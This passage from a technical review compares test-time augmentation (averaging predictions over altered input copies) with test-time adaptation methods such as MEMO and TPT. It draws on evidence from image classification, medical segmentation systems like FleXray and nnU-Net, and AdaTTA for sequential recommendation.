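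Entropy also does not depend on which class is most probable. To measure the effect of leaving this out, Sukumar and Thayasiyam used labels to train two versions of a selection model, giving both the same probabilities but removing the class identities from one. The version with class identities was more accurate in all 40 combinations of dataset and encoder, by 8.60 points on average. The predictions therefore contain information that entropy omits, but the experiment does not show how to use it without labels.

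Crop size is one signal available without labels. Ranking copies by a mixture of entropy and crop area raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%, with improvements on 14 of them. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tuned both the mixture and the number of copies kept, choosing each image's settings from other images so that the rule was not fitted to its own test cases. They left the entropy baseline at its published settings, so part of the gain could come from keeping a better number of copies.

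The audit has other limits. Most comparisons used a stored sample of 2,000 images per dataset, which makes differences below about half a point hard to detect. Sukumar and Thayasiyam reproduced the procedure shared by TPT, ZERO and ADTE but didn't run the original code. The small effect of the gradient step may also depend on the optimiser, because AdamW's step was almost at right angles to the direction of steepest descent (cosine similarity 0.028).

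### Does the audit contradict MEMO's gains?

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also tested MEMO's gradient step on two groups of weights, with nine learning rates over four orders of magnitude. The step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of 54 configurations. Ties count as no improvement here, and they are likely at very low learning rates because almost no answers change.

This is consistent with the gains Zhang and colleagues report, because MEMO makes its final prediction on the original image. The audit measured the change in the averaged prediction, A(θ′, p̄) − A(θ, p̄), while MEMO's gain over the single-pass prediction is A(θ′, x) − A(θ, x). A step can improve the prediction on the original image without improving the average.

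Prompt tuning on ImageNet-A appears to work this way. Results from the audit and from Huang and colleagues together approximate the crossed design. Both studies used CLIP ViT-B/16 with random crops and flips, and kept the most confident tenth of 64 views.

| Prompt | Answer from the original image | Answer from the selected copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.87% | 59.6% |
| Tuned | 53.77% | about 59.6% |

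The first column covers the full test set and the second a sample of 2,000 images, so small differences between the columns mean little. The gradient step adds 5.9 points when CLIP answers on the original image but nothing measurable when it uses the selected copies. The unmodified model is more accurate with those copies than the tuned model is on the original image.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam conclude that "the backward pass can be deleted". This is good advice for a system that averages predictions over selected copies, but a system that predicts from the original image would lose the benefit of tuning unless it also changed how it computes its prediction.

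The audit's finding may not apply to the networks in the MEMO paper. If MEMO's step did not improve the average for RVT*-small, the adapted model's mCE on ImageNet-C would be about 53 or worse for predictions averaged over the copies but 40.6 for predictions on the original images, apart from the effect of the batch-norm adjustment. Before adaptation, the two differed by only 3.6 points. The step seems unlikely to help the original so much without helping the copies, since its objective acts on the copies directly. Measuring the adapted average on RVT*-small would show whether the finding holds for this network.

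### Learning rate, steps and the quality of copies

Huang and colleagues varied one setting at a time on ImageNet-A to see which matter most for TPT and TPS. Both methods make their predictions from the original image.

| Change | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best learning rate | 47.44% → 52.71% | 51.96% → 59.05% |
| One step to twenty | 52.03% → 56.11% | 58.47% → 59.21% |
| More copies | +3.8 points | +7.5 points |
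| All copies to the most confident tenth | 49.07% → 52.03% | 50.75% → 58.47% |
| AugMix to crops and flips | 52.03% → 53.77% | 58.47% → 62.00% |

The learning rate can determine whether TPT helps at all. At its highest rate, TPT was less accurate than CLIP without adaptation, and at its lowest it improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. TPS kept improving up to the highest rate tested. A comparison between averaging and an adapted method could therefore favour either one, depending on how carefully the experimenter tuned the adapted method.

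Huang and colleagues conclude that the quantity and quality of the copies matter more than stronger optimisation. Their results support this for TPS, which gained ten times as much from more copies as from more steps. But TPT gained slightly more from twenty steps than from extra copies.

These experiments don't separate augmentation from adaptation the way the crossed design does, because in both methods better copies improve the answer only through a gradient step that changes the text embeddings. To test whether the copies matter by themselves, an experiment would have to make the same changes to the copies but average the predictions made with the original text embeddings.

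Keeping only confident copies improved TPT by 3.0 points, compared with 18.94 in the audit. The copies differed, since Huang and colleagues used AugMix for this test, but the readout probably explains much of the gap. A crop of empty background enters an average directly, whereas in TPT it affects the answer only through the prompt.

Huang and colleagues also used labels to control the quality of the copies. They let TPT's updates accumulate over ImageNet-A without resets, which normally leads to collapse. When TPT learned only from correctly classified copies, accuracy averaged 62.5% and did not collapse. It fell to 60.0% when a fifth of those copies were replaced with misclassified ones, and to 3.8% when half were. The entropy objective never used the labels, so whether the updates helped or harmed depended on the copies' predictions.

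Even with perfect selection, the gradient step was less effective than a vote. A vote over only the correctly classified copies is necessarily right whenever at least one such copy exists. In the audit, the oracle that used labels to select copies reached 83.4% on ImageNet-A. TPT's 62.5% is much lower, although it used different copies and a different procedure.

### Time and memory

The gradient step accounts for a fairly small part of MEMO's running time when there are many copies. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per image for MEMO with 64 copies, which is 26% longer than the 0.77 seconds for averaging. With four copies, MEMO takes 64% longer than averaging. The gradient step would also account for a larger share of the time if the program made the copies in parallel.

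MEMO takes longer than averaging to process 64 copies, and averaging could process roughly 17 more in the extra time. Those additional copies would probably improve accuracy very little, because averaging over 64 already removes most of the variation from random sampling. The time might be better spent testing more suitable crops or a higher image resolution.

The single-image batch-norm adjustment took 0.025 seconds and needed no copies. For the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, it achieved over three quarters of MEMO's gain in about a fortieth of the time. RVT*-small gained much less from the adjustment, so it isn't a general replacement for MEMO.

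Tuning uses relatively more resources on CLIP. Huang and colleagues measured peak memory of 3.80 GiB for TPT and 1.78 GiB for ZERO. Twenty steps of TPT took 23,943 seconds on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, or about 3.2 seconds per image.

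## Reports from applied systems

In working systems, averaging over altered copies of an input usually adds little to overall accuracy, but it can sharply reduce one kind of error. In an X-ray system, it removed about a third of the falsely detected structures while hardly changing the overlap with the reference outlines. Averaging over separately trained models helped more than averaging over copies in two of the three systems or competitions that tested both.

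### Averaging maps instead of labels

A segmentation network classifies every pixel of an image, or every voxel of a three-dimensional scan, so its output is a map of probabilities. If an alteration moves the contents of the image, the program has to move the map back before averaging. With K alterations T_1, …, T_K and a network f, the averaged probability at pixel i is

p̄_i(x) = (1/K) Σ_k [T_k⁻¹ f(T_k x)]_i,

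where T_k⁻¹ undoes the alteration. A change in brightness or contrast moves nothing, so it needs no undoing.

Suppose a row of four pixels has a bone at its left end. The network's probabilities of bone are (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) on the original and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7) on the mirror image. Mirroring the second map back gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), and the average is (0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). Without mirroring the second map back, the average would be (0.5, 0.15, 0.25, 0.4), and no pixel would be labelled bone at any threshold above 0.5.

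Flips and quarter turns only rearrange pixels, so a program can undo them exactly. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) averages predictions over the original, two flips and three rotations for this reason. Resizing and rotating by other angles require interpolation, which can blur the boundaries the network is supposed to find.

Mirroring is a standard part of *nnU-Net* (2018), a widely used program that configures a segmentation network for each new medical dataset. Mirroring along any combination of three axes gives eight versions of each block of the scan. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half, so up to eight blocks cover each voxel, giving it up to 64 predictions. An ensemble of five networks raises the maximum to 320.

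Mirrored or rotated copies can cause errors even after the output map is moved back into position if the labels or the input values depend on direction. A mirrored left molar looks like a right molar, and moving the map back does not correct the label. This probably explains why turning off left-right mirroring greatly improved an nnU-Net for dental scans in *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation* (2024). In *DualSwinFusionSeg* (2026), a system for finding landslides on Mars, rotated copies lowered accuracy because the input includes the direction of the slope.

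### False structures in FleXray

In *FleXray*, Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2026) present a system that outlines 60 anatomical structures in X-rays from any part of the body. They trained it mainly on X-rays simulated from CT scans and tested it on eight datasets of real X-rays. For each prediction, the system uses the original image and 15 copies randomly altered with flips, inverted brightness, noise and changes in contrast or sharpness. Training also included all of these alterations. Flips don't make the labels wrong because the system gives left and right bones the same label.

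The main accuracy measure is the Dice score, which compares a predicted region A with a reference region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The overlap score is one for a perfect match and zero for no overlap. Butoi and colleagues also counted how many structures the system detected per image that could not appear in that type of X-ray, such as a kidney in a wrist image.

| System | Passes per image | False structures per image | Dice | Time per image |
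|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 3.64 | 0.866 | 15 ms |
| One network, 16 copies | 16 | 2.35 | 0.870 | 288 ms |
| Five networks | 5 | 1.43 | 0.874 | 74 ms |
| Five networks, 16 copies | 80 | 1.18 | 0.875 | 1,242 ms |

Test-time augmentation and ensembling together removed two thirds of the false structures but raised Dice by only 0.009, because Dice leaves out structures that are missing from the reference. A system that outlines every wrist bone perfectly but wrongly labels a kidney in the same scan still gets a perfect Dice score.

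The count of false structures is unusually favourable to averaging because a structure counts as detected if its probability exceeds 0.5 at even one pixel. If a false kidney pixel has a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.4 on the other 15, the average is 0.43 and the false kidney is no longer detected. Averaging could also remove faint real structures, which this count would not include, but the slight rise in Dice suggests that such losses were not widespread. A higher threshold or a minimum structure size might also remove some false detections in a single pass, so either would be a useful control.

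The measure that matters depends on the application. Falsely detecting a kidney doesn't affect a program that measures only the femur, but it causes an error in one that lists all visible anatomy.

### Sixteen copies or five networks

The five-network ensemble removed 61% of FleXray's false structures, compared with 35% for averaging predictions over 16 altered copies, and took about a quarter of the time. Adding the copies to the ensemble removed another 0.25 false structures per image but made prediction almost 17 times slower.

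Separately trained networks probably make less similar errors than one network does on 16 altered copies of an input. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, averaging 16 predictions whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 lowers the squared error by 9%, while averaging five with a correlation of 0.6 lowers it by 32%. These correlations are only illustrative, but they show how averaging a few varied predictions can help more than averaging many similar ones. FleXray's networks were also more varied than ordinary retrained networks, because each learned from a different mixture of simulated images.

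Training the ensemble's five networks took about 320 hours on a graphics processor, roughly 256 more than training one. The ensemble then takes 0.21 seconds less per image than one network run on 16 altered copies, so it would need to process about 4.3 million images to make up the extra training time. This estimate is rough because training used a faster processor than the timing test. The ensemble also needs 2.31 GB of graphics memory, compared with 0.68 GB for one network with copies.

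Judged by Dice alone, choosing a good network could be almost as effective as combining five. With 16 copies each, the separate networks scored between 0.852 and 0.874, and the best was 0.001 behind the full ensemble. But that network was the best in hindsight, whereas Butoi and colleagues used validation data to choose their representative single network, which scored 0.870.

### Mirroring in tumour and lesion segmentation

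Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026*, tested mirroring in an otherwise standard nnU-Net. They trained five networks on overlapping subsets of 1,351 brain scans, then compared one network against all five, with and without mirroring, on 450 other scans.

With one network, mirroring raised Dice by 0.0021 (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0039) for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye. It raised Dice by 0.0011 for the whole tumour and produced no clear gain for the tumour core. With all five networks, mirroring changed Dice by no more than 0.0008 in any comparison, and all the intervals included zero.

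The paper's table of average scores shows a gain of 0.0073 for the dye-enhanced region, over three times the paired estimate. Some scans have no valid score for an empty region, so the averages can cover different scans for different methods. The paired estimate uses only scans with a valid score under both methods, so it better measures what mirroring adds.

Gains were larger on a measure of how closely the predicted boundary follows the reference. Mirroring raised it by 0.0040 to 0.0055 for a single network, and ensembling without mirroring raised it by 0.0056 to 0.0082. Neither clearly raised it further when the other was already in use, so the two methods seem to be partial substitutes in this system. Unlike in FleXray, the ensemble did not clearly improve Dice over a single network.

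Mirroring gave a larger benefit in a system for outlining lesions in CT scans. De Grauw, Scholten and colleagues (2024) report in *The ULS23 Challenge* that using eight mirrored versions of each input raised the test Dice of a standard nnU-Net from 0.651 to 0.665, and that of a stronger network from 0.703 to 0.715. They left mirroring out of their baseline system because it requires eight passes, and the unmirrored network already took almost two seconds per lesion in a competition with a strict time limit.

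Copies can also help find bad segmentations without correcting them. Oguz, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs*, turned disagreement between flipped copies into a confidence score for each scan. For the front of the hippocampus, a brain region, the score's correlation with Dice was between 0.757 and 0.785 in four rounds of testing. A clinic could use such a score to decide which scans to repeat or check by hand. Oguz and colleagues warn that flips may work badly if the network did not see them in training or if the organ is highly asymmetric.

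### A different alteration for each user

Test-time augmentation can also be applied to inputs other than images. A sequential recommendation model uses the items a user has already chosen to predict the next one. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Li and Zhang (2026) altered these histories in several ways, such as removing or inserting items, and averaged the model's predictions over the altered versions.

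The first experiment used purchases of beauty products on Amazon to test whether one alteration suits every user. The table gives the hit rate, the share of users whose actual next item was among the model's top ten suggestions.

| Alteration | Up to 8 items | 9 to 20 items | Over 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.53% | 6.85% | 11.97% |
| Remove items | 6.32% | 6.49% | 11.53% |
| Add noise to item representations | 6.21% | 7.20% | 10.86% |
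| Insert related items | 5.69% | 6.98% | 12.42% |
| Blank out items | 3.94% | 7.30% | 8.87% |

Removing items helped most for short histories but hurt results for longer ones. For medium histories, noise scored best on a measure that rewards placing the correct item near the top, and Li and Zhang name it the best alteration, but blanking out items gave a higher hit rate. The result for long histories is weak evidence because the percentages fit a group of 451 users, in which insertion would beat making no alteration by only two users.

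They also grouped users by the model's internal representation of their behaviour. With three groups, removing items was best for one and cropping the history was best for another. For the third, every alteration lowered the hit rate. Choosing the best option for each group would have given an overall hit rate of 6.73%, compared with 6.45% for the best single alteration. But this choice relied on the test results, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

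Li and Zhang then trained a small network, AdaTTA, to choose one of eight alterations for each history. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network received a reward when its choice moved the correct next item up the list. The recommendation model itself stayed fixed, and it averaged its predictions over ten altered versions of the history. The main comparison covers four datasets and two recommendation models, with results averaged over five runs. These are the hit rates for the top ten suggestions:

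| Dataset | Model | No alteration | Best single alteration | AdaTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | GRU4Rec | 3.76% | 4.74% | 4.92% |
| Beauty | SASRec | 5.84% | 6.57% | 6.92% |
| Sports | GRU4Rec | 1.57% | 2.74% | 3.11% |
| Sports | SASRec | 3.17% | 4.28% | 4.44% |
| Home | GRU4Rec | 0.63% | 1.18% | 1.33% |
| Home | SASRec | 1.60% | 1.95% | 2.05% |
| Yelp | GRU4Rec | 1.58% | 2.07% | 2.17% |
| Yelp | SASRec | 2.53% | 2.97% | 2.99% |

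Across all measures, AdaTTA's relative gain over the best single alteration ranged from 0.67% to 26.31%. The largest was a rise in a ranking score from 0.0038 to 0.0048, and the percentage is large partly because the starting score was so low. In every row of the table, averaging with one well-chosen alteration provided at least two thirds of the total improvement, and choosing the alteration separately for each user added the rest. On the Home dataset with SASRec, AdaTTA took 48% longer than averaging over copies with items removed.

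AdaTTA cannot leave a history unaltered, even though that was the best choice for one behaviour group. Adding this option would be an obvious next test. It would also help to test averaging over a mixture of alterations for every user, which might give some of the benefit without a trained selector.

### Why a finished system may include averaging

A finished system shows whether averaging is practical to run and, if its developers report results with and without it, whether it still helps after other improvements. The mere use of averaging in a successful system is much weaker evidence that it helps. Developers may use it because it worked on their data or simply because it is customary, and those who tried it and dropped it have less reason to report the result. Medeiros's study is an exception, reporting that averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases.

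In the 2025 MIDOG competition, teams had to find dividing cells in microscope images of tumours. Three of the four highest-ranked teams averaged predictions over altered copies of each image. To measure the effect, the organisers switched averaging off in the submitted programs and reported the results in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026). Across the four teams that used it, averaging raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by a mean of only 0.3 points, and the median change was slightly negative. Ensembling raised the score by a mean of 1.5 points across six teams.

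Some developers keep averaging despite seeing little benefit. Kirscher and colleagues used mirroring in their final ensemble, although they found no clear gain from it in a paired comparison. In the Martian landslide system, averaging over flips changed a single network's overlap score by between −0.0006 and +0.0005, yet the final 20-network ensemble averages predictions over four copies of each input.

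Few applied reports give the accuracy on a single altered copy or test an adapted model, so they seldom show where a gain comes from. Khurana and colleagues compared averaging with adaptation for segmentation, using a network trained on street scenes from a video game and tested on real ones. Their measure, mean intersection over union, divides the area shared by the predicted and correct regions by the total area they cover. The unmodified network scored 37.6%, and averaging lowered this to 35.5%. Adjusting batch norm using the single image gave 40.4%, and using altered copies to estimate the statistics gave 42.8%. In two other tests, averaging gained 0.2 to 0.3 points and the adjustment with copies gained 2.2 to 3.2.

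Averaging did better overall than adaptation in a comparison on heart scans. Huang (2026), in *When Online Adaptation Hurts*, trained a network on scans from one manufacturer's machines and tested it on scans from three others. Averaging over 28 resized and flipped copies raised Dice from 0.768 to 0.779, while five adaptation methods lowered it to between 0.674 and 0.742. However, three of the five beat averaging by about 0.02 on the last manufacturer's scans. The evidence is weak because Huang calls the paper a research draft, reports no repeated runs and gives two different scores for the same 28-copy method. The adaptation methods also learned from a stream of scans, whereas Khurana and colleagues adapted to one image at a time. Neither comparison tests averaging over copies with an adapted network, which the crossed design would require.
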